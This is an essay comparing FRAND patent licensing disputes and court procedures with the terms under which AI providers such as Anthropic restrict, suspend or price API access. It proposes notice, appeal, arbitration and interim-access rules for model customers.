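The safety argument doesn't explain which uses Anthropic restricts. Anthropic lets customers train tools that don't compete with Claude, such as programs that judge whether a review is positive, but a rival laboratory would still need permission even if it had excellent safeguards. The argument about copying is better because copying, like patent hold-out, lets firms benefit from someone else's investment without paying for it. Whether this justifies a ban depends on how much copying reduces investment, and nobody has measured this well.

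Even a justified ban should be clear about what it covers. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits all training on outputs without authorisation, while its help page allows it for models that don't compete. But the same page prohibits using outputs "as training targets", which is how a customer would normally train the review program. The help page may count as authorisation, but a customer could lose its account if Anthropic disagreed.

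A narrower clause could ban using outputs to train general-purpose models, expressly permit using them to train specialised models, and expire some time after the provider replaced the model. Providers could also copy the cross-licence and let a competitor train on their outputs if it gave them the same right. Meta went further in July 2024 and dropped the ban for Llama 3.1. Klyman suggests it may have done so to gain market share.

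### Why weak terms still work

Henderson and Lemley doubt that American courts would enforce many of these terms. Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's outputs, and Anthropic assigns whatever rights it has in them to the customer. A provider would therefore have to sue for breach of contract. But federal copyright law can override a contract claim that would recreate copyright where none exists, and the courts disagree about when it does.

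In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that copyright law does not override an ordinary contract between two parties. Another took a stricter view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website whose users transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court rejected its claim as an attempt to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

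These doubts matter most for people who download an open-weight model or find outputs on the web, and less for API customers, who accept the terms and pay for the service. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a promise to pay makes a contract more likely to survive a legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the judge who rejected X's claims over copied posts also distinguished its mass-market terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. A large coding company with a negotiated API contract might therefore have to honour a clause that couldn't bind someone with no contract.

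As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no provider that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms. Providers had only suspended accounts, which they can do without going to court. Unwired Planet, by contrast, went through three technical trials, totalling 20 days, before it got an injunction against Huawei. Two of the four patents tried turned out to be invalid. The judge then put the injunction on hold during the appeals and ordered that it would lapse if Huawei took the licence.

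A provider can close a customer's account before anyone has checked whether a usage policy clause is valid or whether the customer broke it. A startup that depends on Claude will therefore probably obey even a clause that a court would reject. A company that never accepted the terms can ignore them, so the customers who most need protection benefit least from the terms being hard to enforce in court.

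### Notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic's terms for API customers give it several ways to end or interrupt service:

| Ground | What Anthropic can do | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| No reason needed | terminate | 30 days |
| Material breach by the customer | terminate | 30 days, with a chance to put it right |
| The law prohibits the service | terminate or suspend | none in advance |
| Suspected breach by the customer or any of its users | suspend | none in advance |
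| Serving the customer would become materially more expensive | suspend | none in advance |

Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. The parties normally have to spend 45 days trying to settle a dispute before arbitration, and a startup could lose most of its users in that time.

The power to suspend is also very broad. If a coding tool has 50,000 users and one of them writes malware, Anthropic may suspend the whole tool. It may instead suspend only part of the service, and a fair procedure would require it to try that first, for example by having the tool block that user. Suspension on the ground of cost is harder to justify, because it lets Anthropic interrupt a customer that has done nothing wrong.

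Patent law offers a starting point for better procedure. The UK Supreme Court agreed with the parties in *Unwired Planet* that FRAND also requires a fair negotiating process. Under *Huawei v ZTE*, a patent owner must tell a manufacturer which patent it is infringing, and how, before seeking an injunction. A similar rule could require a model provider to name the conduct it objects to and the relevant clause, and to give the customer time to respond, before closing the account.

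A provider can't wait 30 days during a cyberattack, so it should be able to suspend access first and explain within a day or two. It can tell the customer which clause and accounts are involved, and show the rest to a reviewer in confidence. Providers may not want to reveal their detection methods to customers, because a company caught copying a model could learn which pattern of requests gave it away and change the pattern.

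The customer also needs to be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. In 2019 the EU required online marketplaces to give traders reasons for closing their accounts, and usually 30 days' notice. All but the smallest marketplaces also had to have an internal complaints system. Model providers have been less open. Of 14 developers whose transparency reports Klyman cites, eight disclosed whether users could appeal and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons.

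Appeals would also help safety researchers, who may have to break a model's rules to find its weaknesses. Klyman cites a study that found none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for this research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work.

None of this would protect a customer much if the provider could avoid proving a breach by ending the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. ETSI avoids the problem by asking for irrevocable licences, but a permanent right to a model would be excessive, since providers regularly retire old models. A more workable duty would let a provider withdraw a model from everyone, but require an objective reason to withdraw it from one customer while still selling it to others.

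## Who decides disputes, and how fast

A rule that a provider needs an objective reason to drop a customer helps only if someone can quickly decide whether the provider had one. In patent licensing, national courts usually decide such questions. They have found ways to keep products on sale during a dispute, but they can take years to set a price.

### When a patent owner can stop sales

An injunction gives a patent owner much of its bargaining power, so courts limit when it can get one. In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice set out steps for a dominant company that has promised FRAND licences and for the manufacturer it accuses:

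1. The patent owner tells the manufacturer which patent it is infringing, and how.
2. The manufacturer says it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer that includes the royalty and explains the calculation.
4. The manufacturer accepts, or promptly makes a specific counter-offer in writing.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the manufacturer provides security for its use of the patent, such as a bank guarantee.

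A patent owner that seeks an injunction without first taking the steps required of it risks abusing its dominant position, and a manufacturer that stalls can lose its protection against an injunction. The steps don't produce a price, though the Court noted that the two companies could agree to let an independent third party set one.

English courts use a "FRAND injunction", which bans sales until the manufacturer takes a FRAND licence. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Statement of Facts and Issues* in *Optis v Apple*, Apple committed in October 2021 to take whatever licence the court later set, in order to avoid an injunction. It appealed against having to commit before it knew the price, and dropped the appeal only in 2023, after the trial judge set the price at $56.43 million. Apple had offered $35 million in 2018.

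### A licence before the price

An English injunction covers only Britain, but the licence that lifts it can be worldwide. This gives London's judges influence far beyond Britain, and manufacturers now ask them to set worldwide terms even when the patent owner would rather litigate elsewhere.

A manufacturer can get a licence before the final price is set. The Court of Appeal's *Acer v Nokia* (2026) explains that a manufacturer willing to accept FRAND terms is entitled to a licence from the first day it uses the standard. English courts therefore make interim licence declarations, which state that a willing patent owner would grant a temporary licence while the case runs and set out the terms. The owner can still refuse, but the court may then declare that the owner has broken its FRAND promise.

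The court must also set a temporary price without a full trial. It has often started from the midpoint between the two sides' figures, so if the patent owner wants $100 million and the manufacturer offers $20 million, the starting point for the temporary payment is $60 million. In the Nokia case, the judge divided each payment into a sum that Nokia would keep and a sum it might have to return. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) reports that the interim licence between Samsung and ZTE was "jurisdiction-neutral", meaning that a later FRAND ruling from any country could adjust the price. Indian courts instead make manufacturers put up security while a case continues.

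### Munich's shortcut

The Munich Regional Court's 7th Civil Chamber asks whether the patent owner's offer falls within a "FRAND corridor", a range of acceptable prices. If the manufacturer has refused an offer within that range, the owner can get an injunction, and the chamber doesn't need to write a licence.

In 2026 the chamber published guidelines explaining its method. Law360's *Munich's FRAND Guidance Deepens Divide In SEP Framework* says the guidelines give companies a clear way to challenge an offer, though lawyers worry about a growing divide between European patent courts.

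The method is quick partly because it requires less evidence. In *Samsung v. ZTE*, as WilmerHale notes, the chamber cited no evidence for its figure of 8 percent for the total royalty burden. It also dismissed ZTE's earlier licences with Samsung and Apple, which it had not seen because the company that sues largely controls which documents a German court gets.

After granting the injunction, the chamber said in its updated guidelines that it should have reduced the value of ZTE's patents by 15 percent to allow for state incentives to file patents. That reduction would have lowered the top of the corridor. A similar error could decide a case in which the owner's offer was close to the top.

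### Challenging the price of a patent pool

Until July 2026 it was unclear whether a manufacturer could ask an English court to review the price of a patent pool. Tesla wanted to sell 5G cars in Britain. The licensing company Avanci offered it one licence to about 170,000 patents from roughly 65 owners, for $32 per vehicle, according to RPX's *UK High Court Dismisses Tesla FRAND Rate-Setting Case Targeting Avanci 5G Pool*. Tesla thought the price was too high, but Avanci owned none of the patents and had made no FRAND promise itself.

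Tesla sued Avanci and one of the patent owners, InterDigital, in December 2023 and lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. The UK Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed on July 27, 2026. The court said in *Tesla, Inc and another (Appellants) v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026) that nothing in the FRAND promise suggests that it ends when several owners license their patents through an agent. If a carmaker can't realistically negotiate with every owner separately, that supports Tesla's argument that only a licence to the whole pool, at a fair price, would be FRAND.

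The ruling establishes only that Tesla has a real prospect of success. No court has yet decided whether $32 is too much, and Tesla took 31 months to win the right to a trial. Even so, Richter (2026), in *UK Supreme Court hands Tesla landmark win in Avanci 5G pool licence*, calls the ruling the first time a court outside China has confirmed that it can set a worldwide FRAND price for a pool. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *Tesla succeeds in UK Supreme Court patent pool case*, reports that the ruling leaves the future of pool licensing uncertain. If patent owners left the pools, manufacturers could suffer too, because they would have to negotiate many more licences.

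The same problem could arise with models, since Amazon and Microsoft resell access to models that other companies develop. If Anthropic had a FRAND-style duty, it shouldn't be able to avoid that duty by sending customers to a reseller that had made no promise.

### Arbitration at the patent owner's choice

Nokia owns patents essential to two video standards. Starting in March 2025, it sued the computer makers Acer and Asus in Germany, the United States, Brazil, India and the Unified Patent Court, which serves most EU countries. Nokia didn't ask any of these courts to set a price, but Acer and Asus asked the High Court in London to do so.

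Nokia then offered each company an immediate licence, with arbitrators to decide the final terms and adjust the payments. Three arbitrators, none from either side's home country, would work under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). Nokia also agreed to an early exchange of comparable licences and a public summary of the main principles in the award. By the time of the High Court hearing, the two sides had settled most of the terms of an interim licence, and the main dispute was over who would set the final terms.

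On May 12, 2026 the Court of Appeal sided with Nokia and permanently halted the London rate-setting case, according to White & Case's *Arbitration as the new forum for global FRAND disputes*. But six days later the court ruled that one condition Nokia wanted wasn't FRAND and had to be removed (Solicitors Journal's *Acer and Asus secure key win over Nokia as Court of Appeal*). The condition would have made either side suspend lawsuits over other patents if the opponent argued that those patents belonged in the licence.

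WilmerHale's *English Court of Appeal Approves Choice of Arbitration as Global (F)RAND Venue* (2026) calls the Nokia decision controversial because it effectively forces a manufacturer to arbitrate against its will. The Court of Appeal reasoned that if several ways of reaching a licence are FRAND, the patent owner may choose between them. In December the Supreme Court rejected a similar rule in *Optis* that let the owner claim the highest of several FRAND rates. That ruling concerned rates, so it doesn't overturn the Nokia decision, but it gives the next manufacturer a better argument against letting the owner choose the forum.

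Acer and Asus could keep selling computers during arbitration. An API provider that could choose arbitration and cut off service before a ruling would be in a much stronger position than Nokia. A FRAND-style duty could let providers insist on arbitration, but only if they continued service until the arbitrators ruled.

### What it costs to have no single forum

When courts in several countries can set the price of the same licence, each company has reason to file first where it expects to do best. Courts in London, Chongqing and Munich gave Samsung and ZTE three different figures within days. A fourth court, the Mannheim division of the Unified Patent Court, proposed a settlement, according to D Young & Co's *UK FRAND decisions*.

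Courts have sometimes tried to stop foreign courts from hearing a dispute by issuing an anti-suit injunction, which orders a company not to pursue its case in another country. The other country's court may then issue an anti-anti-suit injunction, which forbids the company's opponent to seek such an order. The legal scholar Wentong Zheng writes that these fights have gone as far as anti-anti-anti-suit injunctions.

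The EU has taken two of these disputes with China to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The first, DS611, concerned Chinese anti-suit injunctions. In July 2025 the appeal arbitrators ruled for the EU on the main point. According to a paper discussed in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (2026), the award sets out a limited principle that a WTO member mustn't materially frustrate another member's system for protecting patents. The second, DS632, is about Chinese courts that set worldwide royalties without both sides' consent, and was still pending in October 2026. A ruling against China wouldn't bind Britain, but it would be awkward for London's judges, who also set worldwide terms over patent owners' objections.

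In April 2023 the European Commission proposed moving much of this work to the EU Intellectual Property Office. Before most lawsuits over essential patents, the two sides would have had to go through a procedure there lasting up to nine months, in which a conciliator would make a nonbinding recommendation of FRAND terms. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national courts still do this work.

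Eeva Hakoranta, a former licensing executive at InterDigital and Nokia, argues that no national court should settle worldwide FRAND disputes, according to World IP Review's *Tesla eyes 5G rollout in UK as landmark Supreme Court ruling* (2026). Zheng thinks competition between courts is useful because some countries favour patent owners and others favour manufacturers, and the conflict pushes the law towards a compromise. Zheng compares it to a nineteenth-century dispute over who should pay for cargo lost at sea, in which countries with shipping interests and those with cargo interests eventually agreed on common rules. Good patent law may well develop this way, but the process takes decades and would be little help to a startup that needs a working model this month.

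### Ninety-three months without a price

*Optis v Apple* is an extreme case, but it shows how long a dispute can last when the two companies can afford to continue:

| Date | Event | Months since filing |
|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2019 | Optis sues Apple in London | 0 |
| October 16, 2020 | Optis wins the first patent trial | 20 |
| October 25, 2021 | Apple commits to the court's licence | 32 |
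| May 10, 2023 | Trial judge sets $56.43 million | 50 |
| May 1, 2025 | Court of Appeal sets $502 million | 74 |
| December 2, 2026 | Supreme Court rejects both figures | 93 |

The patent in the first trial expired four days after Optis won, and an appeal court later found that Apple hadn't infringed it. Optis also sued in Texas, where one jury awarded it $506.2 million in 2020, a second awarded $300 million in 2021, and a third found no infringement in February 2026. After the latest London ruling, Optis told Reuters it expected a final rate "in the near term" (Claims Journal).

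Optis filed its claim twelve days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs. The Supreme Court's ruling took more than 40 times as long to arrive as GPT-6 Astra's lead on Epoch's index lasted. Astra had the top score for at most 67 days before Fable 5.2 overtook it, and Fable 5.2 led alone for about eight days.

Even a quicker case would be too slow. Acer sued Nokia on June 11, 2025, and the High Court set terms for an interim licence 190 days later, on December 18. The trial to set the final price would have come after a little more than a year. On the same timetable, a coding startup would get temporary access to a model about two releases newer than the one it had sued over.

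Delay matters less in patent disputes than in disputes over AI access, because money can make up for most of the harm. Apple kept selling iPhones throughout its dispute, and in March 2024 it paid $63.7 million into court. If it turns out to owe more, it can pay the difference with interest. A startup that lost access to its model for even a few months might go out of business before it could be compensated.

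### Who could decide for models

An API dispute can involve separate decisions about whether the customer gets service this week, whether the provider treated the customer worse than its own products, and what the customer should pay. These decisions require different evidence, and no single institution is well suited to making all of them.

Courts can act within days in urgent cases. During the oil shortage of 1973, a supplier stopped delivering petrol to a company that ran filling stations, claiming that the company had exceeded its credit. In *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum*, an English judge temporarily ordered the supplier not to withhold the petrol, because the company had little chance of finding another source and might have gone out of business. But the company had a ten-year contract. A startup whose contract lets the provider end service on 30 days' notice would need a statute or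 a binding pledge before a judge could do much to protect its access. Judges would also have to learn how a model service works, often from experts on opposite sides.

A regulator could build that expertise and compare complaints from many customers. It would be good at writing general rules, such as a minimum notice period and a standard format for service records. It would probably be too slow for individual disputes, since the European Commission needed more than two years to settle what Google owed its search rivals.

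A monitoring trustee is an independent expert who checks whether a company is complying with an order. A trustee with access to a provider's logs could see whose requests went first, which outside audits can't show. The European Commission's 2004 decision against Microsoft required a trustee with access to the company's documents, staff and source code. The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2007 but annulled that part, because the Commission had no authority to give an outsider such broad powers at Microsoft's expense. A law on model access would therefore have to grant the trustee's powers expressly and specify who pays. It would also have to require confidentiality, since the logs contain information about other customers' business.

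The most promising method for price disputes is final-offer arbitration, in which each side proposes a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them. Suppose a provider asks for $1.5 million a month, a startup offers $1 million, and the arbitrator thinks $1.2 million is fair. The startup wins because its figure is closer. If the provider had asked for $1.35 million, it would have won instead. Each side gains from being reasonable, and many companies settle once they realise this.

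A 2017 offer by Time Warner's Turner division is a precedent for keeping the service running during a dispute. When AT&T wanted to buy Time Warner, Turner offered cable and satellite companies the right, for seven years, to final-offer arbitration over the price of its channels, and promised not to withdraw the channels while an arbitration was under way. In 2019 a federal appeals court relied partly on that offer when it allowed the merger.

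Final-offer arbitration is a poor way to decide on safety, because an arbitrator who had to choose between unlimited access and none might have no sensible option. It also gives other customers little guidance unless the arbitrator publishes reasons. The best arrangement for models would probably have a regulator write the rules and keep a list of neutral arbitrators, a trustee check the logs, and arbitrators use final offers only to settle prices. Courts would hear appeals, and service would continue in the meantime.

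### A customer cut off on Monday

Suppose a coding startup pays a provider $1.2 million a month for a million requests, and its contract is up for renewal. The provider wants $1.5 million, and the startup has offered $1 million. At nine on Monday morning the provider suspends the account because one of the startup's 50,000 users seems to be writing malware. The startup suspects that the provider is really using the suspension to get the higher price.

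By Monday evening the provider would have to name the clause and the user. The startup blocks that user and applies to an arbitrator on call. On Tuesday the trustee checks whether the malware requests came from one user or many, and whether the provider suspended other customers for similar conduct. On Wednesday the arbitrator hears both sides by video and finds that blocking the user was enough. Service returns on Thursday morning under an interim access order:

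| Term | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Price | $1.25 million a month, the midpoint, of which the provider may have to return $250,000 |
| Volume | up to 110 billion tokens a month, the startup's usual amount |
| Service | the same public models, speed and updates as similar customers get |
| Shortages | the same percentage cut as other customers |
| Safety | the provider may block dangerous requests and users at once, and suspend the whole account if that fails, but must give the trustee its reasons within 24 hours |
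| Security | a month's payment in advance, and a promise to compensate the provider if the suspension proves justified |
| Duration | 60 days, or until the final decision if that is sooner |

If the startup loses 3 percent of its remaining subscribers each day without the model, it will have lost about 9 percent by Thursday. Under the ICC's emergency procedure, an arbitrator normally has 15 days from receiving the file to make an order, and by then the startup would have lost 37 percent. After 190 days, the time Acer waited, about one subscriber in 300 would be left.

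The two sides can argue about the price for the next few weeks without hurting the startup's users. If the arbitrator picks the startup's $1 million, the provider returns $250,000 for each month. If the arbitrator picks $1.5 million, the startup owes another $250,000 for each month. While the order is in force, it should also stop the provider from ending the contract without a reason. Otherwise, the provider could make the procedure pointless by giving 30 days' notice.

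### When nobody can undo the supply

The strongest objection to such an order is that a mistake may be impossible to reverse. A patent owner can refund part of a royalty that a court set too high. But if an arbitrator wrongly restores access to a customer who then uses the model to break into a hospital's systems, the attack can't be undone. The computing power that customer used can't be recovered either, and another customer may have waited for those 110 billion tokens.

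Judges are also wary of ordering a company to keep running a service. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making shop open, partly because a court might have to rule repeatedly on whether the chain was complying. Ordering an AI provider to serve a competitor could lead to similarly repeated complaints about slow answers and missing features. A trustee would handle many of them, but someone would have to pay for the trustee's time.

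These are good reasons to refuse interim access to restricted models. If Anthropic hasn't approved a customer for Mythos 5.2, an arbitrator with two days and incomplete evidence shouldn't overrule it. The same should apply if the evidence suggests that the customer itself, not just one of its users, is planning an attack.

The objection is much weaker for a model that anyone can buy. The provider already serves thousands of strangers with the same safeguards, so one more month of service to a customer it knows adds little danger. A wrongful cut-off can also be irreversible, since the startup's subscribers who leave in the first week may never come back. An order that holds the startup to its usual volume, with the same cuts as everyone else, takes away little that other customers had before Monday. If the startup wants more capacity to grow, it can wait for the final decision.
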